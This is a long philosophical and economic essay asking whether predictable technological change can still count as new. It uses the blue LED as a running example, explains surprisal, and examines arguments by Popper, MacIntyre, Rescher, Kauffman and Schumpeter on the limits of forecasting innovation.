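# Can Predictable Technological Change Still Be New?

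## The claim that predictable innovation is no longer new

Innovation studies is the field in which economists, sociologists and management scholars try to explain where new technologies and practices come from, how they spread and how they change a society. One practical hope is that people who understood how innovations arise might be able to predict them, or at least produce more of them. In *Destructive Creation, Creative Destruction, and the Paradox of Innovation Science*, a review of more than a hundred articles from across the social sciences, Cao, Chen and Evans (2022) argue that this hope is self-defeating. Once people have understood the stable patterns of innovation, codified them and built them into institutions, "the subject ceases to be innovation". They call this the paradox of innovation science.

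The three authors deny that their claim that predictable innovation is no longer new is "merely a play on words". They argue that innovation matters because it defies expectation and drives change, and that it stops doing either once an economy has absorbed it into its routines. Each wave of innovation also changes what people count as new, so a theory fitted to the last wave may miss the next. On this view, the patterns that researchers discover are therefore mostly short-lived, or else a sign that innovation has already moved elsewhere.

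One of the findings they review gives the idea some support. Sociologists of networks have found that people who bridge otherwise unconnected groups have a broader view than their colleagues and more chances to combine ideas. But firms that keep the same alliances year after year innovate less, and ties across newly opened gaps restore the effect. A firm that treated bridging as a formula for innovation and made its position permanent would therefore lose the benefit.

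Cao and colleagues add power as a second mechanism, arguing that successful innovators grow rich enough to defend themselves against the next wave. As evidence, Cao and colleagues cite rising market concentration and the difficulty new ideas have getting noticed in crowded sciences. This is decent evidence that established structures slow change, but weaker evidence about prediction, since a dominant firm can block a rival without having forecast anything. Their paradox combines two conditions, that innovation has become predictable and that institutions have absorbed it, and most of their evidence concerns absorption.

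Cao and colleagues also cite Karl Marx and the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter as predecessors. Both saw capitalism as an engine of innovation, they write, but neither believed that it could innovate "predictably and sustainably". Yet an economic system might be doomed and still develop in a foreseeable direction, which is roughly what Marx thought. Schumpeter held both that innovation cannot be foreseen and that it was becoming routine. Cao and colleagues end by hoping for a more "predictive" study of innovation, so they presumably do not think that every successful forecast stops an innovation from being new. They do not make clear which forecasts would, or in what sense of "new".

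### From invention to diffusion

Some of the confusion comes from the word "innovation", which people use for several stages of one process. Invention is creating a new device, method or idea for the first time. Innovation is putting something new into economic or social use. Diffusion is its spread from the first users to everyone else. Fagerberg (2003), in *Innovation*, notes that innovation may come decades after invention, often because something else it needs does not exist yet. Leonardo da Vinci reportedly had quite advanced ideas for an aeroplane but no engine to power it.

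The white LED lamp, now an ordinary household light bulb, shows the stages. A light-emitting diode (LED) is a small semiconductor device that glows when current passes through it. Red LEDs date from the 1960s, and yellow and green ones followed, according to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Physics recognizes research leading to high brightness blue LEDs*. Blue LEDs were much harder to make, and white ones depended on them. Nakamura (2018), who shared the 2014 Nobel Prize for the blue LED, explains in his Nobel lecture that a phosphor coating turns part of the blue light yellow, and that the eye sees the mixture as white. The invention was making an efficient blue LED in the laboratory. The innovation came in 1993, when the Japanese company Nichia put the first bright blue LED on sale, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Release of the world's first commercial indium-gallium-nitride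 / gallium-nitride blue LED*. Diffusion was the spread of LED lamps through homes and streets.

The stages are hard to separate in practice. As Fagerberg points out, the first versions of nearly all important innovations were crude, and later improvements may matter more economically than the original. So anyone who forecasts the date of an innovation has to choose what to count. The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018* (2018), the international guide to measuring innovation, uses a broad definition. It counts a product as an innovation if the firm has not offered it to its users before, even when other firms have sold it for years. By that definition, a lamp maker that adds LED bulbs to its catalogue long after its competitors has innovated, even if everyone expected it to. Predictable innovation in this sense is common. Cao and colleagues use a more demanding and more interesting standard, starting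 from things that are new to the world.

Even on this account, though, one stage of innovation follows a well-known pattern. The number of people who have adopted a successful innovation tends to follow an S-shaped curve. In the simplest model, everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else, and the rate of new adoptions is proportional to the number of adopters multiplied by the number of potential adopters who remain. Growth starts slowly, speeds up, and then flattens as the non-adopters run out. This doesn't mean that anyone can predict the curve's height and timing from its first few points. But scholars codified the pattern long ago, and people still adopt new things in much the same way, which suggests that the paradox, if it holds, applies mainly to invention and first use.

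### Four things that "new" can mean

The white LED lamp was historically new in the 1990s because no such lamp had existed before, regardless of what anyone had expected. Cao and colleagues observe that a claim of novelty requires a nearly complete record of what came earlier, because an earlier example may exist where nobody has looked. But gaps in the record only make it harder to find out whether the lamp was new; they don't affect whether it was.

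Surprise differs from novelty and requires an observer. Psychologists and computer scientists have had to separate the two because their experiments kept mixing them. According to *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013), detecting novelty means checking memory for an earlier encounter, whereas surprise arises when an observation conflicts with a prediction. A locked car door is familiar, but it surprises a driver who has just pressed the unlock button. Surprise and novelty also affect behaviour differently. In the experiment reported in *Novelty is not surprise*, people used surprise to adjust how fast they learned, while novelty led them to explore.

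Something can be both new and expected. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) illustrates this with a memory game in which a player watches cards being turned over and guesses the next one. After a run of cards not seen before, the player expects another unseen card. If an old card reappears instead, novelty falls and surprise rises. The player can confidently expect a new card without knowing which one it will be, and much technology forecasting depends on the same possibility.

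A third sense, conceptual novelty, covers things that nobody could have described with the concepts available beforehand. An engineer in 1850 could have wished for a cold, efficient electric lamp but could not have described an LED, because the description needs the concepts of electrons and semiconductors, which physicists did not yet have. By the 1980s the blue LED was no longer novel in this way. Researchers knew what kind of device they wanted and roughly which electronic property the material had to have (a band gap of about 2.6 electronvolts), but they could not make it. How common conceptual novelty is remains debatable. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, whom Barto and colleagues discuss, thought that any new experience an adult has will resemble familiar ones closely enough to be classed with them. Barto and colleagues are less sure, and allow for observations that no existing category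 can represent.

Finally, "new" sometimes means disruptive, meaning that the change upsets existing plans, firms or lines of research, as the LED lamp did to makers of filament bulbs. Disruption differs from combining old parts into something unusual. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) argues that in science the replacement of dominant ideas is a separate mechanism, which theories of recombination overlook. Disruption can also be predictable, since a bulb maker may foresee the end of the filament bulb years ahead and still have to close the factory.

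### What a forecast can be about

Forecasts also differ in what they commit the forecaster to. Three statements that somebody might have made about lighting in 1985 show the range:

- By 2010, a lamp with no filament will give several times as much light per watt as a household bulb. This is an aggregate forecast. It predicts a rate, cost, date or performance level and leaves open which invention will bring it about.
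- The lamp will consist of a blue LED made of gallium nitride under a yellow phosphor. This is a content forecast, a prediction of what the invention will be and how it will work.
- Households will use less electricity for lighting, and filament bulb factories will close. This is an effect forecast, about what the technology will do to an economy or society.

A person can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. In the 1980s researchers had two main candidates for an efficient blue LED, zinc selenide and gallium nitride. Zinc selenide looked far more promising. Researchers grow the crystal on a base, ideally one with nearly the same atomic spacing, and the mismatch was about 0.3% for zinc selenide against 16% for gallium nitride on sapphire. *Fascinated Journeys into Blue Light* (Akasaki, 2018), by another of the Nobel laureates, lists "many" researchers for zinc selenide and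 "few" for gallium nitride. By 1991 researchers had made a working laser from zinc selenide. But zinc selenide devices wore out quickly, so researchers gave the material up, and gallium nitride became the material used for efficient blue LEDs.

Some researchers may have chosen zinc selenide because it was easier to grow, so the number working on it is not a direct measure of how likely they thought it was to succeed. Still, a forecaster who predicted an efficient blue LED by the mid-1990s, and followed the majority in expecting it to be made of zinc selenide, would have got the aggregate forecast right and the content forecast wrong.

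### Ten bits or almost none

Surprise has a standard measure, which makes the central difficulty with the paradox easy to see. If an observer gives an event the probability *p*, then the surprisal of the event, in bits, is

$$S = -\log_2 p$$

Each halving of an event's probability adds one bit of surprise. Suppose two imaginary physicists in the 1980s estimated the chance of an efficient gallium nitride LED within ten years. A sceptic put it at 1 in 1,024, which is 1 halved ten times, so the device's arrival would have carried 10 bits of surprise. A colleague with better crystals put it at 97%, so the same arrival would have carried about 0.04 bits. The surprise would have differed only because their expectations did, since the diode's structure and date of manufacture were the same for both.

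Surprisal is also additive, so an observer can calculate how much comes from each part of an outcome. The sceptic might have reached 1 in 1,024 by giving an even chance that some efficient blue LED would appear within ten years, and a 1 in 512 chance that such an LED would use gallium nitride. The first part contributes 1 bit and the second 9, so most of this sceptic's surprise came from the content of the innovation rather than the aggregate forecast.

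Surprisal has limits as a measure. As Barto and colleagues stress, it always depends on a model or context, so we can ask how surprising the LED was only if we specify to whom and when. An event to which the observer assigned zero probability has infinite surprisal, but an event the observer could not have described has no surprisal value, because it was never on the list of outcomes. The formula therefore cannot measure conceptual novelty. High surprisal also doesn't necessarily make an event important. Every frame of static on an old television screen is extremely improbable, yet viewers soon find static boring because it teaches them nothing.

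Whether predictable innovation can be new depends on what "new" means. If it means surprising, the claim that predictable innovation is no longer new is trivially true, because a predictable event is by definition one with low surprisal. Evans, at least, has used the word this way. In *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, Shi and Evans (2019) define the "novelty" of a paper or patent by a surprisal formula and find most research strikingly predictable.

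If "new" means not having existed before, the claim is doubtful. The colleague's estimate of 97% did not create a blue LED, and the device would have been just as unprecedented if the colleague had told no one the number. A defender of the paradox could cite Barto and colleagues' remark that surprise "often—perhaps always—accompanies novelty". If it always did, nothing unsurprising could be novel, and the paradox would apply to this historical sense of "new" as well. But their argument relies on the assumption that an observer could not have predicted the novel item, which is more plausible for an animal meeting a strange object than for an engineer with a specification. The assumption also cannot settle the question here, because the dispute is about whether people can predict what does not yet exist.

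Disruption is an intermediate case, because a forecast reduces it only if people act on the forecast. If the bulb makers read a forecast and believe it, they may change their plans in time, and the new technology will then disrupt them less.

There is also one way a forecast might remove historical novelty itself. Fagerberg dates an invention from the first occurrence of the idea. A content forecast detailed enough to work from already contains the idea, so whoever makes that forecast has made the invention, and nothing remains to be predicted. This argument looks strong for putting a yellow phosphor over a blue LED, an idea that fits in a sentence, but weaker for gallium nitride, where many people had the idea and hardly anyone could grow the crystal.

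## Popper and his successors: future knowledge cannot be known in advance

The idea that a detailed enough forecast of an invention already contains the invention has a well-known predecessor in philosophy. Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, used a more general version of it against historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws which let social scientists predict its course. He had Marxism mainly in mind. By his own account, the main arguments of *The Poverty of Historicism* show only that historicism is a poor method. In the preface of 1957, however, he announced that he had since found a refutation, and that "for strictly logical reasons" nobody can predict the future course of human history. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history* quotes his outline, which has five steps:

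1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theory of historical development from which to predict history, as physicists predict from theirs.
5. So historicism aims at something impossible, and collapses.

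Only the first two steps are premises. The first links history to knowledge, and McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of antibiotics. Few people would dispute this step, and it excludes no forecast by itself. The second step excludes forecasts of what scientists will find out. The third extends the exclusion to whatever in history depends on their findings, and the last two apply the result to historicism.

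McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who argued from limited resources and a growing population that mass starvation would soon be inevitable. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population. But the example supports Popper less than it seems to, because Malthus's mistake was to assume, in effect, that farmers would learn little. Someone who assumed that harvests would keep improving, without knowing how, would have made a better prediction.

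Popper immediately qualified the argument. He wrote that economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions, and that the refutation covers historical developments only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains the distinction he relied on. A conditional prediction tells us what will follow if some event happens first, while a prophecy leaves out the "if". Scientists can turn a conditional prediction into a prophecy when they know that the conditions hold, as astronomers do with eclipses. Over long periods, though, this works only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, such as the solar system. Popper thought that modern society was surely not such a system.

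Popper's argument depends heavily on the phrase "only so far as". His third step overlooks that a development can depend on new knowledge and still be predictable, if many different discoveries would lead to it. Makers of filament bulbs, for example, lost business to the LED, which required new knowledge. But an equally good lamp made of zinc selenide would have hurt them just as much as one made of gallium nitride. Their loss required some discovery, and it hardly mattered to them which one.

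### Whether the second premise is empty

Popper thought the second step convincing in itself. In the blog post's wording, he wrote that if human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". McDonough quotes the sentence with "know" in place of "anticipate", which makes it close to a tautology, whereas the blog post's version is a substantial claim if anticipating includes guessing correctly or giving the right answer a fair probability. That claim is sometimes false, since a few researchers were betting on gallium nitride in the 1980s.

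Doubts about Popper's logic go back at least to 1978, when Peter Urbach published *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* David Gordon makes the most direct attack on the second step in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*. Gordon argues that Popper simply defines future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later and that we lack now, so it follows that we have none of it. If somebody correctly predicted what scientists will accept fifty years from now, that prediction would not be future knowledge by Popper's definition, so no successful prediction could ever count against the premise. Gordon compares this to a professor's valid but uninformative argument that a class won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know the right answer to a question they don't know the right answer to.

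The economic journalist Samuel Brittan seems to have seen the same feature as a merit. In a blurb that Routledge prints for the book, he wrote that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology", because the future depends on new knowledge that "by definition" we do not have today.

Gordon is right that a definition cannot show that unforeseen discoveries lie ahead. This does little to weaken Popper's argument, because his claim is conditional and Gordon too would bet that things we don't know now will influence history. The more serious problem is that the definition hides the difference between stating something and knowing it. In *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, Rosenberg (1993) defends the requirement that additions to scientific knowledge pass tests of predictive success. If we accept that requirement, an idea becomes knowledge only some time after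 it is first stated, because it must be tested first. In the meantime, people can state the idea, bet on it and be right without yet knowing it. A physicist who said in 1985 that gallium nitride would beat zinc selenide was in this position.

Popper can conclude that history will stay unpredictable only if he expects knowledge to keep growing and affecting history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered this extremely likely. But that is a very general forecast about the long-run course of history, so he needs a mild form of the doctrine he is attacking.

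### A machine asked for its own results

Popper admitted that his remark about tomorrow was not a logical proof, but said he had one elsewhere. That proof, he said, showed that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. An early version appeared in 1950, in a two-part article on indeterminism in physics, and the long version in *The Open Universe* in 1982. There he argued against the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who had imagined an intelligence that could calculate the entire future because it knew all the laws of physics and the position and velocity of every particle.

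Popper replaces this intelligence with a predictor, which *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) describes as a real machine that takes measurements, computes by physical means and outputs its answer on a display or a tape. Such a machine is part of the world it is used to predict.

Suppose that on Monday somebody asks the machine what result it will first reach on Friday. To answer, it has to work out the result. If it does so on Wednesday, then it first reached the result on Wednesday, and the question rested on a false assumption. If it needs until Friday, it has not predicted the result.

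Popper's own proof is more elaborate. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, distinguishes a physical obstacle to self-prediction from a logical one, which Popper derived from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. According to the theorem, any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Takács points out that Popper's proof therefore depends on whether the theorem applies to physical predictors. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books, agreed with Popper about Laplace without relying on the theorem. He had already rejected Laplace's argument because he thought no calculator smaller than the universe could contain the necessary information. He also thought it reasonable to say that no calculator can predict its own future "with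 certainty".

Popper then extends his argument from machines to people, holding that if no predictor can predict its own future results, no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. This argument is better than the remark about tomorrow because it explains what stops us, but it rules out fewer predictions. A program computing the trillionth digit of pi cannot report the digit before computing it, but it can report immediately that the answer will be a whole number from 0 to 9, and it can estimate from its progress when it will finish. A predictor that cannot predict its own results in full can still predict a good deal about them, including their date. Maynard Smith's phrase "with certainty" also allows probabilistic predictions.

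### Predicting the wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within the next ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then stops in dismay, having just invented the wheel. Nobody can now fulfil the prediction, because predicting the wheel requires explaining what a wheel is, and the first person to explain that has invented it.

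MacIntyre used the unpredictability of invention to argue against managerial expertise. Beadle and Moore (2006) explain in *MacIntyre on Virtue and Organisation* that he thought managers base their authority on a claim to control social outcomes effectively. Such expertise would require law-like generalisations that predict and explain in the way those of natural science do. MacIntyre concluded that the several sources of unpredictability in human action, including invention, make such knowledge impossible and managerial expertise a myth.

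The story improves on Popper's preface by avoiding Gordon's complaint about the definition of knowledge. Even a lucky guess about the wheel requires the idea of a wheel, but not the knowledge that anyone can make one.

But the wheel is a convenient example, because once somebody has described it, most of the inventing is done. Many other inventions, such as Leonardo's aeroplane and the gallium nitride LED, are much harder to build than to describe. A forecaster could have predicted either one precisely, and somebody would still have had to build the first working device. MacIntyre restricts his conclusion to inventions that consist essentially in a radically new concept. This restriction seems right, and it excludes a large part of engineering from the argument.

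### Detail, concepts and importance

In *The problem of future knowledge* (2012), Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, is clearer than Popper about what people can still predict. He sees "no inherent problem" in predicting that a certain discovery will be made, but he thinks we cannot fathom the nature of the discovery. If we could predict discoveries in detail, he writes, we could make them in advance.

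Part of his case is a trade-off between detail and security. Someone looking at a tree might estimate its height at about 25 feet, be quite sure that it is within 5 feet of that, be virtually certain that it is within 10, and be completely sure that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. The same holds for forecasts, and elementary probability shows why. Let *C* be a content forecast and *A* an aggregate forecast that must come true if *C* does. Then

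$$P(C) \le P(A), \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log_2 P(C) \ge -\log_2 P(A)$$

The imaginary sceptic of the 1980s, for instance, thought an efficient blue LED of some kind was much more likely than one made of gallium nitride. Detail therefore makes a forecast riskier, but not impossible. The sceptic's better-informed colleague was nearly sure that the LED would be made of gallium nitride.

Rescher, like MacIntyre, bases his impossibility argument on concepts, but he considers longer stretches of time. Ancient people who owned swords did not know that a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, and they could not have understood these facts if somebody had told them. Aristotle could not have understood modern genetics without learning the science from the beginning. Rescher argues that we therefore cannot predict even the questions of future science, let alone the answers. However, he is writing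 about workers from a "substantially earlier period", and the argument weakens as the interval shrinks. A geneticist would understand most of what other geneticists will discover in the next five years, and geneticists are already asking many of the questions.

Rescher's boldest claim is that more important innovations are less predictable. He reasons that unpredictability is itself a key component of importance. If so, the claim is partly true by definition, the same problem Gordon found in Popper. Rescher's examples are more informative. While studying chicken cholera, Louis Pasteur accidentally inoculated some chickens with a weak culture, and they fell ill and recovered. When he later gave them a fresh culture, strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken, they stayed healthy. Pasteur had discovered, while looking for something else, that weakened germs can protect against disease.

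Rescher's other example is less convincing. After the chemist Frederick Soddy had speculated about atomic bombs, the Nobel laureate Robert Millikan wrote that it was "highly improbable" that there was any appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap. Rescher uses this to show how badly experts predict science, and Millikan did predict badly. But Soddy had already imagined what Millikan dismissed, so the case counts against the view that nobody can conceive of extremely important innovations in advance. We need data on papers and patents, rather than a few famous cases, to tell whether important work is generally less predictable.

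Rescher also writes that we can "confidently" say that future science will predict and control things better than ours does, though we cannot know how it will do so. He sees no conflict between this aggregate forecast and the rest of his argument.

### Possibilities that nobody can list

Rescher observes that geologists can estimate how much gold or oil remains undiscovered because they know the extent of the Earth, but nobody can estimate how much knowledge remains undiscovered because nobody knows how much there is to know. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his co-authors make a similar but more technical claim.

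Physicists describe a system by its phase space, the set of all the states the system could be in. For seven balls on a billiard table, these are the possible combinations of positions and velocities, and a physicist can specify them in advance. Kauffman argues in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) that biologists cannot do this for evolution, because evolution keeps changing what is possible, in ways that nobody can state beforehand. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) conclude in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that nobody can write laws of motion for evolution like those physicists write for moving bodies.

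Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction*, a supplement to an article on economic growth, explains the idea with the evolution of fish. Some early bony fish had lungs that helped their gills supply oxygen. The air in the lungs also happened to affect how well the fish floated, and over time the lungs evolved into swim bladders, which fish use to control their buoyancy. Biologists can explain this change afterwards, but to foresee it they would have needed a list of every use that every part of every animal might one day have. The supplement applies the same reasoning to the economy, where new goods can give old ones completely novel uses. Nobody can list future innovations by combining existing ones, because nobody knows which features of the existing ones will turn out to be useful.

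Popper's arguments rule out certain knowledge of the future, and Kauffman's would also rule out assigning odds to it. Assigning probabilities requires a sample space, a set of outcomes that covers every case. A gambler who cannot predict a coin toss can still give the odds because the possible outcomes are known to be heads and tails. If nobody can state a sample space for future innovations, then on this view they have no meaningful probabilities and therefore no surprisal.

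As a claim about all forecasts of innovation this is too strong. Let *A* now stand for the arrival by 2010 of an efficient lamp without a filament. It will happen or it won't, so

$$\Omega = \{A,\ \text{not } A\}, \qquad P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$$

and the sample space is complete without a list of possible lamps. A forecaster of the 1980s could also have gone into more detail, with zinc selenide, gallium nitride and "something else" as the three outcomes, and put 10% on "something else". What the forecaster could not have done is divide that 10% among materials that nobody had thought of. Kauffman's objection holds there, for the contents of the last category, which is also where conceptual novelty would be. It is fair to ask where the 10% comes from, given that things nobody has thought of have no individual track record. They may have one as a class, though, and statisticians have devised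 ways to estimate how often something unlisted turns up.

The comparison with evolution is also limited, because fish did not evolve the swim bladder on purpose, but inventors often have specific goals, as several laboratories did when they tried to make a blue LED. Anyone who knows those goals can use them to forecast.

Knowing the set of possibilities is also not enough for foresight. According to *Emergence* (2025), experimenters discovered most new states of matter without a prediction to guide them, even though theorists already knew the laws that the microscopic parts obeyed. So physics has regularly surprised physicists, although it is Kauffman's model of a science that can state its possibilities in advance. Some of these surprises probably arose because the calculations were difficult, and better methods would reduce them. *Emergence* warns against confusing what is impossible to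 predict in principle with what is very hard to predict in practice, and we cannot tell from a history of failed predictions alone which of the two we are dealing with.

### A secret laboratory and a television set

Popper's arguments are about what "we" can predict of "our" knowledge, so they may not apply when the forecaster belongs to a different group. Suppose that a company had secretly made a bright gallium nitride LED in 1988. Its engineers could have predicted, in detail and on excellent evidence, what Nichia would put on sale in 1993. Neither the remark about tomorrow nor the proof about self-prediction excludes this content forecast of other people's future knowledge, because the engineers already knew how to make the LED and were not predicting themselves.

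Takács reports Popper's reply that once the predicted group learns of the prediction, its behaviour depends partly on the predictor's, so the two become one system and the predictor again has to predict itself. Takács illustrates the problem with an imaginary superintelligence that knows every law of physics and lives in a fully deterministic universe. It has to predict whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon, and it must press a button of the matching colour at 11:59. A simple circuit, which the superintelligence understands perfectly, registers which button it pressed and lights the other bulb, so its prediction is wrong every time.

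The secretive engineers need not worry about this. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2010), Rummens and Cuypers argue that the paradox arises only when the predictor is part of the physical universe, the prediction becomes known to the system it is about, and that system acts to falsify it. The engineers have told nobody. Even if they had, Nichia would have had no reason to abandon a profitable lamp to prove a rival wrong. Takács objects that Rummens and Cuypers neglect the case in which a predictor predicts itself. That objection is reasonable for humanity as a whole, which has no outsiders to consult, but it does not affect one firm's forecast about another.

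So an outsider can predict another group's discovery. But the engineers could predict the LED only because they already had it, so the case weakens Popper's argument less than it first seems to. Across the two firms, the LED was first made in 1988, and no forecast of this kind came before that. To predict a discovery that nobody had made, an outsider would need to have the new idea, like the speaker in MacIntyre's story.

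The television is a harder case for Popper. Gordon mentions that some people predicted it at the beginning of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set. He does not pursue the example because he thinks he can refute Popper more directly, but it is arguably the better objection. The telephone and the cinema had already given these people the concepts they needed, so they could say that television would bring moving pictures from far away, as the telephone brought voices.

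MacIntyre's story does not allow for a forecast like this, because describing a wheel almost amounts to explaining how it works. Yet the Stone Age speaker could have predicted that within ten years people would drag a heavy load with half the effort. That would have been a real forecast, and somebody else would still have had to invent the wheel. The prediction of television was similar. It specified a performance and left the mechanism open, which makes it closer to an aggregate forecast than to a content forecast. A follower of Popper may correctly say that it therefore predicted no new scientific knowledge. Popper's argument does not exclude it for that reason, and it would still have been useful to a cinema owner.

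### Which forecasts the argument excludes

Popper and his successors come close to ruling out only one kind of forecast, the content forecast, and only for ideas that nobody has yet had. When people have an idea but cannot yet make it work, as with gallium nitride in 1985, a forecaster may describe the future device wrongly, but a correct description is logically possible.

The argument from future knowledge does not apply to aggregate forecasts, because they do not specify any unknown idea. Popper objects to them separately on the grounds that a trend, unlike a universal law, is a fact about one place and period and can reverse when the conditions behind it change. He names technical progress as one of the trends that people mistake for laws. This is a good warning to anyone who extrapolates a rising curve, but it is a much weaker objection. It shows that an aggregate forecast may fail,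 while the argument from future knowledge was supposed to show that success was impossible. Popper did not deny that trends exist or that it is useful to observe them.

The more an invention's effects depend on its details, the more a forecaster must know about the invention to predict them. Someone could foresee that a new kind of lamp would hurt filament bulb factories without knowing what the lamp would contain. Foreseeing what antibiotics would do for medicine required some idea of a drug that kills bacteria inside the body without harming the patient. Popper's qualification about the influence of knowledge fits the antibiotics case well but the lamp case badly.

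These arguments do not establish Cao and colleagues' claim that innovation stops being new once it is predictable. They do imply that an idea somebody has predicted in detail is no longer new, since nobody can predict a new idea in detail. But the idea was new when it was predicted. In MacIntyre's story, the wheel is old ten years later because it was invented during the conversation, so the prediction only gave it an earlier date and a different inventor. An aggregate forecast does not even do that, because it leaves the idea for somebody else to have. Popper and his successors give good reasons to think that people will not predict radically new ideas in detail, but no reason to think that a change will be less new because people have predicted its date, rate or effects.

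## Schumpeter: innovation cannot be foreseen, yet it is becoming routine

Popper's argument was mainly a logical one about knowledge. Joseph Schumpeter came to a similar conclusion from economic history, and applied it to innovation rather than invention. But he also thought innovation was turning into routine work with predictable results. He held both views for at least twenty years, and both appear in an article he published in 1947, three years before he died.

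### Adaptive and creative responses

Schumpeter (1947) complained in *The Creative Response in Economic History* that economists often think they have explained a change once they have named its cause, such as a tariff or a growing population. But the same cause can have opposite effects. A tariff on imports may let domestic producers sell more at a higher price, or it may lead them to reorganise the whole industry and produce so much that the price falls below its level before the tariff.

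Producers who expand within their existing practice make what Schumpeter called an adaptive response. Producers who reorganise the industry make a creative response, because they do something outside that practice. He gave creative responses three characteristics:

1. An observer who has all the relevant facts can always understand a creative response afterwards, but "practically never" beforehand. Nobody can predict it "by applying the ordinary rules of inference from the pre-existing facts".
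2. It changes the situation for good. No bridge leads from the new situation to the ones that might have arisen without it.
3. It has something to do with people: how able they are, which fields the able ones go into, and what individuals decide.

Schumpeter assumed an observer who already has all the facts, so he wasn't blaming bad forecasts on poor information. He also held that creative responses have lasting effects on an economy, which would mean that even someone interested only in the long run can't ignore the unforeseen ones. But he gave no historical case in support, and the claim is surely not true of every effect, since any good enough lamp would have hurt the makers of filament bulbs.

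Schumpeter thought that creative responses in a capitalist economy come from entrepreneurs, people who do new things or do old things in a new way. The new thing could be as modest as the Deerfoot sausage, an American brand, or as important as Bessemer steel. He distinguished entrepreneurs from inventors, who produce ideas but need not carry them out. The philosopher Leibniz, for example, suggested a Suez Canal, but his suggestion had no influence on economic history for two hundred years.

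The canal differs from the wheel in MacIntyre's story because Leibniz's contemporaries already had the idea of the canal, but could not have said who would dig it or when. So Schumpeter's kind of unpredictability can persist after an invention is common knowledge.

### Why the entrepreneur is not an explanation

Schumpeter had gone further fifteen years earlier in *Entwicklung* (German for "development"), a 1932 essay for the fiftieth birthday of the economist Emil Lederer. There he asked how one style of painting gives way to another. Florentine painting had one stable style in the thirteenth century and another in the fifteenth. Historians can list the changes in wealth and social structure in between, but those changes do not determine the new style, since painters could have reacted differently.

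Schumpeter argued that attributing novelty to a "creative personality" only names the novelty, or at best locates it, and does not explain it. This argument undercuts his own best-known idea, because the entrepreneur is the economic version of the creative personality. In *Development by Joseph A. Schumpeter*, their introduction to the essay, Becker, Esslinger and colleagues (2005) conclude that he considered the explanation of novelty the most important unsolved scientific problem.

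He did at least define the problem. A growing and richer population explains better roads and more mail coaches, he wrote, but however many coaches people add, they never get a railway. He used "norm" for the set of proportions among prices and quantities towards which an economy tends under given conditions. Growth changes the norm continuously. Development is a transition from one norm to another that nobody can divide into infinitely small steps. If $N(t)$ is the norm at time $t$, the difference is roughly

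$$\lim_{h \to 0^+}\,[N(t+h) - N(t-h)] = 0 \ \text{ in growth}, \qquad \neq 0 \ \text{ in development}$$

Schumpeter believed that economists could draw this line in figures. That seems optimistic. The first railway carried few of a country's passengers, so a graph of total miles travelled might show no jump when it opened. The jump from coach to railway was in the kind of transport people used, and an aggregate figure can rise smoothly through such a change.

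Schumpeter thought economists could predict a good deal about development, since they can find out where new things tend to appear and how they win acceptance. He thought the only thing they cannot predict is the kind and strength of the new thing itself. Like Popper's argument, this rules out content forecasts. It also rules out many aggregate forecasts, because they predict strength, such as how much cheaper, faster or brighter something will be.

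Schumpeter himself concluded that extrapolating a trend is impossible in principle. A fitted curve only summarizes what has happened. He argued that extending it would require a theory that derives the next norm from the present one, and that no such theory can exist. Even a striking regularity would therefore hold only for the period observed.

This argument shows only that economic theory gives no reason to expect the trend to continue, which is less than Schumpeter claimed. A trend can continue for reasons that nobody understands, and Schumpeter allowed that a fitted curve may serve a practical purpose in a particular case. The argument also doesn't show how often trends break, which has to be learned from the historical record.

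He also considered the objection that economists fail to predict novelty only because they know too little. He granted that people foresee more when they know a situation better, and that someone who can enter into another person's thinking may sense quite well what that person will do. But he denied that this helps science, which still cannot derive the new from the old. He softened this view only in the last lines, where he wrote that "impossible" had been the wrong word and that it would be more correct to speak of a new task.

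### Specialists who deliver what is required

Ten years later, Schumpeter seemed to think that business had found a way to make innovation more predictable. In a section of *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) titled "The Obsolescence of the Entrepreneurial Function", he wrote that "innovation itself is being reduced to routine". He said that teams of trained specialists increasingly "turn out what is required and make it work in predictable ways", and that people could now calculate many things that had once needed a flash of genius.

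The 1947 article explains why this would make entrepreneurs less important. Entrepreneurs need to see opportunities that nobody can yet prove and have the willpower to overcome other people's resistance. Schumpeter thought both abilities were losing value. As more becomes provable, firms rely less on hunches and more on "figuring out". Modern people may also put up less resistance to new goods and methods. He compared the entrepreneur to the military commander, who mattered less once campaigns became more calculable.

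Only one of these reasons concerns prediction. If customers accept new goods more readily, an innovator needs less force of character, but it is no easier to foresee which goods the innovator will offer. A society could therefore lose its heroic entrepreneurs while innovation remained as hard to forecast as before.

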